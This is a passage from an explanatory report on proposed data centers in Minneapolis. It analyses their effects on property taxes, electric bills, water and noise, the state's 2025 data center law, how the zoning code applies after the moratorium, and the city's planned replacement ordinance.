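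Meta's hyperscale campus in Rosemount gives some support to Higgins's view. The Dakota County assessor expects the campus's total property tax bill to be $2.6 million in 2028, Martucci reported. At the 3 percent rate above, that implies a taxable value of about $87 million, far less than investors paid for a basement data center and some offices in Minneapolis. The comparison is rough, because Rosemount's tax rates are different and the campus may still be growing in 2028, but it makes $235 million look high as an assessed value for the Sleep Number building.

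### Tax breaks and other revenue

Property tax is only part of a data center's effect on public finances. Minnesota ended its sales tax exemption on data centers' electricity in 2025 but still exempts their computer equipment, according to *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026). The exemption has minimum requirements for size and investment, so a small downtown project might not qualify. A project that did would avoid about $6.9 million in state sales tax on $100 million worth of servers, more than a year of property tax on the Sleep Number building's added value in the estimate above. Operators replace servers every few years, so the tax savings could recur.

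Whether that counts as a loss depends on what the company would have done without the exemption. The state gave up $6.9 million if the company would have bought the same servers for the same building anyway, but it gave up nothing if the company would have gone to another state, because there would have been no sale to tax. Members of a state commission that reviews tax breaks split 2-2 in January on whether the benefits justify the cost, though they voted 3-2 to continue the exemption, according to the Minnesota Legislative Budget Office (2026). Taxpayers across Minnesota share the cost, so Minneapolis homeowners bear only a small part of it.

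Cities can also reduce a company's property taxes directly. Hermantown's agreement with Google would give the company roughly $70 million in property tax relief, MPR News (2026) reported. News reports mention no such deal for downtown Minneapolis, but a developer could ask for one. Such a deal would cancel some or all of homeowners' savings.

Data centers would also bring the city revenue through its franchise fee, which the tax debate mostly left out. Every Xcel customer in Minneapolis pays this fee as a percentage of the monthly electric bill. If the Sleep Number data center ran at its full 21 megawatts all year and paid 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its bill would be about $15 million, and each percentage point of the fee would bring the city about $150,000. None of that revenue would go to the regional pool, and the amount would not depend on the assessor's valuation. The city spends part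 of the fee on climate and energy programs, so not all of it would reduce the need for property tax.

### How many conversions it would take

A single conversion hardly changes a homeowner's bill, so the tax argument depends on how many there could be. Using the same favorable assumptions:

| Goal | Conversions like Sleep Number |
|---|---|
| Replace the commercial tax base Minneapolis lost for 2026 | About 6 |
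| Save the $400,000 home's owner $409 a year | About 18 |
| Bring the residential share of taxes back to 47.4 percent | About 43 |

Nobody is proposing 18 data centers, which would draw nearly 380 megawatts, as much as a hyperscale campus. In FOX 9's *Data center proposed for former Star Tribune site sparks debate in Minneapolis*, Duininck said the Downtown Council wanted data centers at "only a couple sites - a half dozen." Six would save the homeowner about $140 a year, and the eight projects that Xcel mentioned to council members would save about $190. Those savings would be noticeable, but they assume that every project matches the most successful sale so far and that the assessor accepts every price.

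Few buildings are candidates for conversion, mainly because of power. Real estate broker John McCarthy told Axios that the key question is "Can you get power into the building?" He said a conversion is very hard without an existing data center to expand or a larger footprint. Many downtown buildings lack the infrastructure, and their upper floors usually cannot hold the heavy equipment. The vetoed ordinance would have barred servers from the first and second floors, so an owner would have needed a building with unusually strong upper floors or permission to use the basement.

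The conversions that have gone well were in buildings that had already housed data centers. Sleep Number's building had one, as did the former Wells Fargo operations center on Washington Avenue, where Sherman Associates has city approval to expand from 6 megawatts to 26. In Chicago, Legacy paid $40 million for the former headquarters of the options exchange Cboe, a building that had also once held a data center. Two local firms had bought it for $12 million a year earlier and raised its value largely by bringing in more power, according to CoStar News' *Flip of former Cboe Global Markets headquarters in Chicago* (2025). An ordinary office tower on Marquette Avenue lacks that history, so the Sleep Number price is weak evidence of how much value a few floors of servers would add there.

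Duininck himself expects data centers to be "a tiny part of the conversion story." He told Twin Cities Business that they might take 5 to 10 percent of downtown's vacant space, or roughly 400,000 to 900,000 square feet. That is three to six data centers at the ordinance's maximum of 150,000 square feet each.

Data centers could still lower residents' property taxes indirectly. Don Kohlenberger, a consultant on the Wells Fargo project, argues that rent from a basement data center would reassure lenders and give owners time to fill the offices above or convert them to housing. If that happened, the upper floors could add more to the tax base than the servers did. The Sleep Number building provides little evidence for this argument, because its office tenant moved in before Legacy expanded the data center.

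A data center might also displace housing. Sherman had planned a $400 million residential project at the Wells Fargo building before deciding to market the building for its underground data center, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Former Wells Fargo operations center in Minneapolis up for sale* (2025). Apartments have a class rate of 1.25 percent, and cities contribute none of their value to the regional pool. If the project had been worth what it cost, it would have given Minneapolis about $5 million in tax capacity, twice what the city would keep from another Sleep Number. But Sherman gave up on the apartments, and they can't lower residents' taxes unless someone builds them.

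## Effects on electricity, water and noise, and what the city may regulate

Another conversion like the Sleep Number building would save the owner of a $400,000 home about $24 a year in property tax, and an extra $2 on the monthly electric bill would cancel that saving. Opponents of data centers worry about water and noise as well as electric bills, but most of the public evidence on these effects comes from hyperscale campuses rather than the 10- to 20-megawatt projects that Duininck calls typical downtown.

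### How a data center changes other people's electric bills

Xcel's customers pay for fuel and for equipment such as wires, substations and power plants. Fuel costs rise as customers use more electricity, while equipment costs stay about the same. A new customer who can use existing equipment helps pay for it, so other customers can pay slightly less. If the new customer needs a new substation or power plant and does not cover the cost, other customers pay more.

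Xcel told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had served data centers downtown and elsewhere on its distribution system for more than 15 years, and that new ones can put "downward pressure on customer rates." Its chief executive, Bob Frenzel, said the same about data centers "if done correctly," according to FOX 9's *Xcel Energy CEO*. Xcel has a commercial interest in new customers, and it did not say in either statement how much spare capacity downtown has.

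Duininck, who claims that downtown has spare electrical capacity, told MPR News that using it might slow rate increases, but he would not promise lower rates. He may be right about the local wires, since empty offices use little power. But downtown shares its power plants with the rest of Xcel's system, so unused capacity in the wires on Marquette Avenue does not mean that Xcel has generation to spare.

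A rough estimate suggests that one data center would barely change other customers' electric bills. A 20-megawatt data center running at full power all year would use about 175 million kilowatt-hours and, at 8 cents each, pay Xcel $14 million. The estimate assumes that half of this covers the extra cost of producing the electricity and half helps pay for existing equipment. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission, which sets Xcel's rates, approved an increase of $127.3 million, or 3.4 percent, for 2026, which implies total bills of about $3.7 billion a year. The $7 million that the data center pays toward existing equipment would therefore lower other customers' bills by about 0.2 percent, or 19 cents on a $100 monthly bill.

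The same project would raise bills only if it added more than $7 million a year in costs that it did not pay for. If equipment costs Xcel about 10 percent of its price each year, that equals roughly $70 million of new equipment for one customer. Eight such projects could save other customers about $1.50 a month, but they would be more likely to use up the spare capacity that the saving depends on.

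Darren Nelson of the Center of the American Experiment, a conservative Minnesota think tank, cites a study in which the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that data center growth lowered average residential rates by about 6 percent from 2019 to 2024. That supports Xcel's reasoning, but an average over those years is weak evidence about whether a utility can absorb the much larger campuses developers are now planning.

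### What the utilities commission decides

Minneapolis has no power over electric rates. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission decides what Xcel can charge and how to divide its costs among groups of customers. In May, the commission (2026) approved special rules for Xcel's "very large customers," meaning new customers that need at least 100 megawatts. The rules also cover new customers that need between 20 and 100 megawatts if serving them requires significant changes to the electrical system.

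These customers must pay for all the transmission and distribution upgrades they need. The default contract lasts 15 years, with a minimum bill based on 80 percent of the capacity the customer reserved. A company that reserved 100 megawatts and used only 50 would still owe the minimum for 80. Xcel must also get the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's approval for each customer's service agreement, after a public comment period, according to the commission's *Very large electric customers and the PUC process*.

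A 10-megawatt data center downtown would be too small for these rules. A 20-megawatt one would just reach the lower threshold, which applies only to projects that need major system work. A developer could stay below that threshold by asking for 19 megawatts, and Xcel's ordinary rules would then determine what the project paid toward upgrades. The Wells Fargo expansion from 6 megawatts to 26 would add 20, but the lower threshold refers to new customers and may not cover an expansion.

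The commission's rules also apply to each customer separately. Eight 20-megawatt projects would together need 160 megawatts, which is more than the main threshold, but none would reach it individually.

Even the special rules may not fully protect other customers. In a filing before the commission's decision, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2025), which represents households and small businesses in rate cases, argued that minimum bills and exit fees are not enough if the rates are wrong. If Xcel underestimated the cost of serving data centers by 10 percent, a data center could pay every bill and still leave other customers to cover the difference. The commission adopted some of the office's recommendations, including a separate customer class that makes these costs easier to see.

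The dispute has since moved to Google's planned campus in Pine Island. Frenzel says the existing grid can handle the campus and that Google will pay for the new power generation. The attorney general's office told the commission in October that Xcel had not shown the agreement to be reasonable and that other customers could face billions of dollars in costs (*Attorney General Ellison's office raises concerns about energy costs and transparency*, 2026). By the estimate above, each $1 billion spread over 15 years would add about 1.8 percent to bills, roughly nine times what one downtown data center might take off. The commission's decision about Pine Island will therefore affect Minneapolis households' electric bills much more than any single downtown project.

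### Water use depends on the cooling system

Data centers use water mainly to cool their computers. In evaporative cooling, some water turns to vapor and carries heat away, so the operator must keep adding more. A closed-loop system circulates the same liquid through sealed pipes and can run for years without a refill, according to Grist's *Nebraska wants data centers to come clean about water usage*.

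KTNV's *Water required* reported that a Google data center in Henderson, Nevada, used more than 404 million gallons of water in 2025, while one with closed-loop cooling in North Las Vegas used 551,000. The two may differ greatly in size, so cooling probably does not explain the whole gap.

Duininck says small downtown data centers use about as much water as other buildings there. Public reports give no measured figure for any of the eight already operating, but three calculations give a sense of the range for a 20-megawatt one:

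- A presentation on the City of Farmington's website puts evaporative cooling at up to 15 gallons a minute per megawatt. At that rate all year, the data center would use about 158 million gallons.
- Removing a megawatt of heat by evaporation alone takes about 7 gallons a minute, or around 70 million gallons a year for 20 megawatts. Cooling towers need extra water to flush out minerals.
- The proposed 708-megawatt campus in Farmington would more than double the city's daily use of 2.14 million gallons, according to CBS News' *Farmington residents push back against massive data center*. The same ratio gives at least 22 million gallons a year.

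The first two figures are high for Minnesota, where cold air can do much of the cooling in winter. Even 158 million gallons a year is only about 430,000 gallons a day, while the city's water system delivers tens of millions. Minneapolis draws its water from the Mississippi River, so a downtown data center using city water would not drain an aquifer, which was the fear of Hart of the Sierra Club. Used cooling water downtown would normally go through the sewers to a treatment plant, so Wonsley's warning about contaminated water is also hard to apply there.

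A closed loop would make Duininck's comparison plausible, but operators have a financial reason to choose evaporative cooling. Closed loops usually need more electricity, and water is generally much cheaper than electricity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI data centers are less thirsty now, tech giants say*. Newer equipment reduces the extra electricity needed. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, has designed a system that accepts cooling liquid at 45 degrees Celsius, so fans are often enough to cool the liquid.

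The state's Department of Natural Resources controls how much water users take from rivers and aquifers. A data center connected to city water can rely on the city's permit, so the department would not normally review a downtown project separately.

### Noise and backup generators

A 21-megawatt data center shares the Sleep Number building with offices and a showroom, which suggests that owners can keep server noise away from other tenants. According to the Farmington presentation, computer noise stays deep inside a concrete building. Outdoor cooling fans and generators are more likely to bother neighbors. Closed-loop systems often rely on those fans, so a project designed to save water could be louder.

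The vetoed ordinance's 20-foot distance from exterior walls could have had only a limited effect on noise because it applied to equipment inside. The required sound plan would have been more useful because, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council set to consider data center regulations ordinance*, it also had to cover equipment outside the facility. Frey's veto also stopped the ordinance's changes to the city's rules for backup generators, substations and battery storage.

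Data centers keep backup generators, which usually run on diesel. Duininck argues that downtown's power is unusually reliable because falling trees do not bring down the lines. That would reduce emergency use of the generators, but operators still have to test them regularly, and diesel exhaust contains soot and nitrogen oxides.

A 20-megawatt data center might have ten 2-megawatt emergency generators. If the operator tested each one separately for half an hour a month, neighbors would hear five hours of testing a month. Federal rules generally allow each emergency generator up to 100 hours of testing and maintenance a year, and this schedule would use six. The time of day may therefore matter more to neighbors than the annual limit, and a permit condition can restrict when testing happens.

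The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency issues air permits for sites whose generators could pollute enough to require them, and it sets the state's noise limits. Outside homes, sound generally may not exceed 60 decibels for more than half of any daytime hour, or 50 at night. A city cannot set a stricter decibel limit, but it can use zoning to keep noisy equipment away from homes.

Environmental review can reveal more about a project. Faribault's council decided that a planned campus of up to 500,000 square feet did not need a full environmental impact statement. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy appealed, arguing that the city knew too little about noise and generator pollution. According to KLFD's *Appeals court*, an appeals court agreed that the city had not taken a "hard look" at the environmental effects. A few server floors in an existing tower are less likely to need such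 a review, so the Minneapolis ordinance's disclosure of generator use was more valuable for them than it would be for a campus.

### Why the city can require disclosure but not a cap

According to the City of Minneapolis, the state building code governs the parts and systems inside a building, and Minnesota cities may not add requirements of their own. The council therefore cannot require a closed-loop cooling system or a more efficient chiller. Zoning lets the council decide where a data center goes, how large it is and what an application must contain, so it can ask applicants for their expected energy and water use.

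FOX 9 reported that cities cannot limit energy or water use at all. The building code does not fully explain this, since a cap on total use would leave the choice of equipment to the owner. But a low enough cap would in practice determine which equipment the owner could use, and an electricity cap would also interfere with service that the utilities commission regulates.

Disclosure would still have been useful, mostly before construction. Once a data center opens, the city, which runs the water system, can read its meter, and Xcel knows how much electricity it uses. Estimates in an application would have let officials and neighbors see the expected water and electricity use before anyone approved the project. But a high estimate would not by itself have violated the ordinance.

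The council controlled electricity use indirectly by capping white space, a measure Shaffer called "a bit of an imperfect measure." A data center with the maximum 150,000 square feet would draw 15 megawatts at 100 watts per square foot and 60 megawatts at 400. At the higher density, a data center with only 50,000 square feet would draw 20 megawatts, enough to reach the commission's lower threshold, but the ordinance would not require it to buy renewable power.

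### Would buying renewable power have added clean power?

The Great Plains Institute (2026), a nonprofit that advises local governments, says many of them have clean energy plans that do not account for data centers. The vetoed ordinance's renewable power requirement for larger data centers was an attempt to address this gap. Chowdhury said the premium paid to Xcel would help build renewable energy on the wider grid "through the purchase of renewable energy credits," FOX 9 reported.

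A renewable energy credit is a certificate showing that a wind farm or other renewable source produced one megawatt-hour of electricity. Whoever holds the credit can claim to have used that electricity, although the power reaching their building does not change. A data center drawing 20 megawatts all year would need about 175,000 credits to cover its use. If the credits added 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to the price of electricity, the data center would pay about $1.75 million more a year.

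Whether the purchase adds clean power depends on where the credits come from. If Xcel supplied them from a wind farm that opened in 2015 and would keep running anyway, the data center's power would be labeled green, but the grid would get no extra wind power. If subscriptions paid for a new wind farm that Xcel would not otherwise have built, they would add clean electricity. Minnesota already requires utilities to reach carbon-free electricity by 2040, so the new farm would count as an addition only if it exceeded what Xcel had to build to comply, or opened sooner.

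Google's Pine Island agreement is more direct. Google would pay a special charge to support 1,400 megawatts of new wind power, 200 megawatts of solar and 300 megawatts of long-duration storage, according to Xcel Energy. A downtown operator could not support that much, but it could help pay for a specific new project.

The commission ordered Xcel to file a separate clean energy and capacity tariff by December 1, 2026, to help very large customers obtain new clean power, according to ELPC's *Minnesota Puts Data Centers on the Hook for Clean Energy*. Wyckoff (2026), presenting for the state Commerce Department, describes such tariffs more broadly as voluntary options for commercial and industrial customers. If downtown data centers could use one, the city could name it in a future ordinance. The vetoed text called only for "a renewable energy rate option," so operators could have picked a cheaper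 option that might not add any new clean power.

### The 2025 state law and the bills that stalled in 2026

Minnesota passed its main data center law in a special session in June 2025. The House approved it 85-43 on June 9 and the governor signed it five days later, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 16* (2025). The Senate passed it 40-6, according to Freshwater's *Minnesota water policy outcomes from the 2025 session*. The law was a compromise that extended the sales tax exemption for data center equipment from 2042 to 2077, as Clean Water Action notes, in return for new rules on energy and water.

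Large data centers must pay the full cost of their electricity, and the commission's rules for Xcel are based on that requirement. They also pay into an account that helps low-income residents save energy. The law requires them to consider water-saving cooling but not to use it, according to MPR News.

If a data center is likely to consume more than 100 million gallons of water a year, the Department of Natural Resources can ask the company about water sources and expected use before it applies for a permit. The department can ask about use on the busiest day and in the busiest month as well as in an average year, according to the Minnesota Legislature (2025). The Minnesota House research summary says the answers are not public. The Minneapolis ordinance would have required less detail, but from data centers of any size.

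Lawmakers considered several further restrictions in 2026 but passed none. Sarah Mooradian of CURE, an advocacy group, supported statewide standards because local governments otherwise compete to offer developers the best deal. Tom Dicklich, who leads the state's building trades council, wanted to see how the 2025 law worked first, since much of it "really hasn't even kicked in."

| Measure | Where it applies | Would it cover a 10- to 20-megawatt downtown site? |
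|---|---|---|
| Commission's rules for Xcel | 100 megawatts, or 20 with major system work | Only at 20 megawatts with major system work |
| 2025 water review | More than 100 million gallons a year | Very unlikely |
| 2026 bill: separate water permits | Hyperscale data centers and other large industries | Probably not |
| 2026 bill: two-year pause | New data centers; no minimum size reported | Possibly |
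| 2026 bill: ban on nondisclosure agreements | Local officials; no minimum size reported | Probably, if officials had one |

If the proposed pause had no minimum size, it would have affected downtown Minneapolis most. It would have stopped even the projects the city's own moratorium exempted. Its sponsor, state Senator Jen McEwen, plans to reintroduce it in 2027. The ban on nondisclosure agreements had support from both parties but failed after business groups argued that companies need confidentiality early in negotiations.

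## What rules apply after the moratorium

Anyone who wants to open a data center in Minneapolis still needs a conditional use permit from the Planning Commission, so Osman was wrong to say after the failed override that there was "no regulation on data centers." Since November 21, owners outside downtown have again been able to apply for that permit, and the code sets few limits on what they can request. Chavez's warning of "open season everywhere else," which CBS News also reported, was therefore more accurate.

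### What the existing code requires

The *Minneapolis City Zoning Code* has no entry for data centers. They would be illegal if no rule covered them, because the code prohibits any use that the zoning administrator, the official who interprets the code, can neither fit into an allowed category nor match to a similar use on the list.

City staff avoid that result by treating data centers as "communication exchanges," which the code classes as a basic utility, along with electric substations and bus turnarounds. The North Loop Neighborhood Association's *Stay in the Loop* reported this in August after asking the city how it would handle a proposal in the neighborhood.

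The City of Minneapolis' *Land Use Handbook* (2026) lists communication exchanges as a conditional use in ten of the city's 15 primary zoning districts. These are both downtown districts, both production districts, all four commercial mixed-use districts and two of the three residential mixed-use districts. The code excludes communication exchanges from the urban neighborhood districts, which are mostly housing, and from the transportation district.

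The same table lists no floor area limit or special standards for communication exchanges. An owner can therefore propose a data center of any size, in a new or existing building, that fits the site's general limits on height and bulk. The code does not require renewable power, a minimum distance from homes or an estimate of water use. The Planning Commission can still attach conditions to a permit. Expanding an existing data center also requires a permit.

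Three of the ten districts also require shops or other active uses at street level, and a communication exchange does not count as one. Away from the city's designated commercial corridors, a 2,000-square-foot café could satisfy the rule, and servers could fill the rest of the building.

Until November 21, the moratorium blocked the Lake Street warehouse owner in the earlier example from installing 5,000 square feet of servers, and the vetoed ordinance would have blocked them permanently. If the warehouse is in one of the ten districts, its owner can now apply to install 5,000 or 50,000 square feet. The Nicollet Mall owner, whose 60,000-square-foot project was exempt from the moratorium, faces the same permit process as before.

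The city must mail a notice to people who live within 350 feet of a site, and neighbors can testify and appeal, so "open season" is still an exaggeration. But the commission appears to have granted every conditional use permit it considered in 2025. McLaughlin's description of the situation before the November vote, that there were few defined limits, is more accurate than either council member's.

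### The Wyman Partridge approval

Around November 30, the Planning Commission reportedly approved a small, 13,600-square-foot data center in the Wyman Partridge Building, in downtown's Warehouse District. It was the first approval reported after the moratorium.

The project could have gone ahead during the moratorium. The building is inside the downtown boundary, and the project's size is about 4 percent of the 350,000-square-foot threshold. Most of the city's review probably took place during the moratorium, because the city would have had to publish notice of a November 30 hearing by November 20. The approval is therefore not a sign that developers rushed in once the moratorium ended.

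The project would easily have met some of the vetoed ordinance's standards because it is in an existing downtown building and is far too small for the renewable power requirement to apply. At 100 to 400 watts per square foot, it would draw between 1.4 and 5.4 megawatts, less than the projects Duininck calls typical.

Other standards could have forced design changes. The servers would have had to stay off the first two floors and away from the outside walls. In a building with floors like those in the earlier example, a project this size would have needed more than one floor. The building would also have needed a main use other than the data center.

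The biggest difference is that the council, not the Planning Commission, would have had the final decision.

### The Star Tribune printing plant and other named sites

The most contested proposal of the year was Legacy Investing's plan for a 20-megawatt data center at the former Star Tribune printing plant, at 800 North First Street. The company, which expanded the Sleep Number data center, agreed to buy the 13-acre site. According to the Downtown Council, the project could also have included housing and shops.

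City staff evidently considered the project exempt, since they were working on Legacy's permit application in August, when the moratorium would otherwise have forbidden it. The plant is south of Plymouth Avenue, inside the exemption's boundary. The exemption's size threshold applied to data center space, not land, so the 13-acre site (roughly 566,000 square feet, as CBS News noted) was not too big, although some coverage suggested it was.

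Legacy met residents on August 19. Residents asked about power, water and noise, and some complained that the developers hadn't brought enough details, according to CBS News' *North Loop residents question developers over proposed data center*. The developers said the data center would use about as much water as a few homes, which is plausible only with a sealed cooling system. The neighborhood association wanted a legally binding commitment to include other uses on the site. Its planning committee said it had too little information to take a position on the permit and asked the city to delay the hearing by a month.

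Frey's office also would not endorse a site used only for servers. A spokesperson said the mayor was open to a data center there but that "it can't be the whole thing."

The Planning Commission was likely to hear the case in October, but Legacy withdrew from the purchase before then, as MPR News' *Developer withdraws proposed North Loop data center* (2026) reported on September 11. The newspaper company told FOX 9 that it still intended to maximize the property's value (*Developer scraps plans for proposed data center at Star Tribune site*). Another buyer could propose a data center there under the existing code, but could face opposition from the same neighbors.

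| Site | Inside the moratorium's downtown boundary? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wyman Partridge Building, Warehouse District | Yes | Planning Commission reportedly approved 13,600 square feet around November 30 |
| Former Star Tribune printing plant, 800 North First Street | Yes | Legacy withdrew in September |
| Former Wells Fargo operations center, 255 Second Avenue South | Yes | Has approval to expand from 6 megawatts to 26; went on the market in August 2025 |
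| Sleep Number building, 1001 Third Avenue South | Yes | Operating, with 10 more megawatts planned |
| Dayton's Project basement, Nicollet Mall | Yes | Duininck mentioned it in June as a possible site |

All five sites are inside the boundary, so the moratorium would have stopped a project at any of them only if the project added at least 350,000 square feet of data center space. The moratorium's expiry therefore changed little for known projects. The risk Chavez described comes from unannounced projects outside downtown.

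### When a project is safe from new rules

City staff told the North Loop Neighborhood Association in August that the existing code applies to a project if they mark its application "complete" before any new rules from the council take effect, even if the commission has not yet approved the project.

By that test, the Wyman Partridge project might not have been subject to the vetoed ordinance even if Frey had signed it on November 19. Staff would normally have had a complete application before sending notice of the hearing.

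Preparing a complete application can take weeks. Legacy notified the neighborhood of its plans on August 11, and staff expected a complete or nearly complete application by September 23, about six weeks later. If the council passes new rules on December 17 and Frey takes as long to decide as he did in November, the rules could take effect around December 24. A Lake Street owner who started work the day the moratorium ended would have less than five weeks to complete an application before then. An owner who prepared the paperwork during the moratorium would have a better chance of finishing in time.

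The staff test is more generous than Minnesota courts require. In *Ridgewood Development Co. v. State* (1980), the state Supreme Court explained that developers gain a vested right to finish a project once they are far enough along in building it. Filing an application is not enough, so the council could probably write a stricter cutoff into the new ordinance.

Minneapolis has considered a stricter rule before. A draft of its 2023 zoning code let owners finish projects under the old code only if they already had a building permit and any required environmental approvals. Owners usually get a building permit after zoning approval, so a developer with only a complete application would have had to start again.

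A project already in development can still be subject to a new moratorium. In Inver Grove Heights, a 55,000-square-foot data center on Carmen Avenue East was in development when the city adopted its one-year moratorium, according to MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights exempts data center project from city moratorium* (2026). The project was not automatically exempt, but it got an exemption in September.

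### The replacement ordinance

The Planning Commission will hold its hearing on the replacement ordinance on December 14 at 4:30 p.m., and the City of Minneapolis expects the council to take it up on December 17. Council members would have three days to respond to testimony and any changes the commission recommends, compared with the month they had between the October hearing and the final vote.

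The city's announcement gives the timetable and the general goals, which are to define data centers, limit their size and location, require estimates of energy and water use, and reduce noise. It does not describe the new text or specify whether the council would vote on each project. The vetoed ordinance had the same goals, so little can be inferred from them about how the replacement differs.

Frey has offered to sign the original staff framework, which makes it a better guide to what could become law. The version staff showed a council committee in August would have required a conditional use permit and estimates of energy and water use, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey says data centers should be regulated*. It would also have banned new buildings solely for data centers and barred new data centers from being a property's only use.

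The ordinance needs seven votes with Frey's consent or nine without it. An override vote has to wait for a later meeting, so another veto would probably leave the existing code in place into January.

The seven members who passed the November ordinance could pass the same approval requirement again, but they would still be two votes short of the number needed to override a veto, or one short if the reported 7-5 count is correct and the member who crossed over joined them again. A version without the requirement would be easier to enact, since all 12 members present on November 9, including some who wanted a ban, voted for one that Frey's office supported.

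The end of the moratorium has given council members who want a vote on each project a stronger reason to settle. Under the existing code, data centers can open on commercial corridors across the city, with no cap on server space. The November 9 compromise would have barred new data centers outside downtown and the North Loop. If these members reject a similar compromise because it lacks project votes, they would keep rules that are looser almost everywhere. Members who want data centers downtown have less to lose from delay, because developers there can already apply.

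Holding out for an approval requirement could still make sense for a council member who expects few applications in the next few months and thinks public opinion will persuade enough other members to support it. Once the council passes permanent rules without the requirement, adding it later would mean repeating the whole amendment process.

### Whether the council could impose another moratorium

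The council can no longer extend the first moratorium, but it could try to pass a new one. The state statute limits extensions but does not expressly address a second interim ordinance on the same subject.

The city would meet the basic conditions for a second pause, since it has scheduled a hearing on a change to its land-use rules. A short pause would be easier to defend, because one that ended by May 21, 2027, would stay within the statute's one-year limit even counting from the start of the first. A developer could argue that anything longer was an extension of the first pause. The city would also have to explain why it needed more time after staff had finished their study and the council had passed rules.

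A court would also consider the city's motives. In *Medical Services v. City of Savage* (1992), the Minnesota Court of Appeals rejected an interim ordinance that a city used to delay a single project. In *Pawn America v. City of St. Louis Park* (2010), the state Supreme Court upheld one that blocked a pawnshop already seeking approval, because the city was studying its rules in good faith. A citywide pause on data centers would look more like *Pawn America*, unless the council passed it in response to one unpopular application.

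Frey could not immediately stop a new pause, because it would again take effect when a council member introduced it. If the council took as long as it did last time, the pause would be in effect for five weeks before the final vote. Frey could then veto the ordinance, and supporters would need nine votes to override him.

Because of the council's usual notice requirement, a new pause might not begin much before the replacement rules could take effect. It would be more useful if the December vote on those rules failed or Frey vetoed them. Oakland, California, voted in November to extend its pause until October 2027, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Minneapolis's published timetable for December includes only the replacement ordinance.
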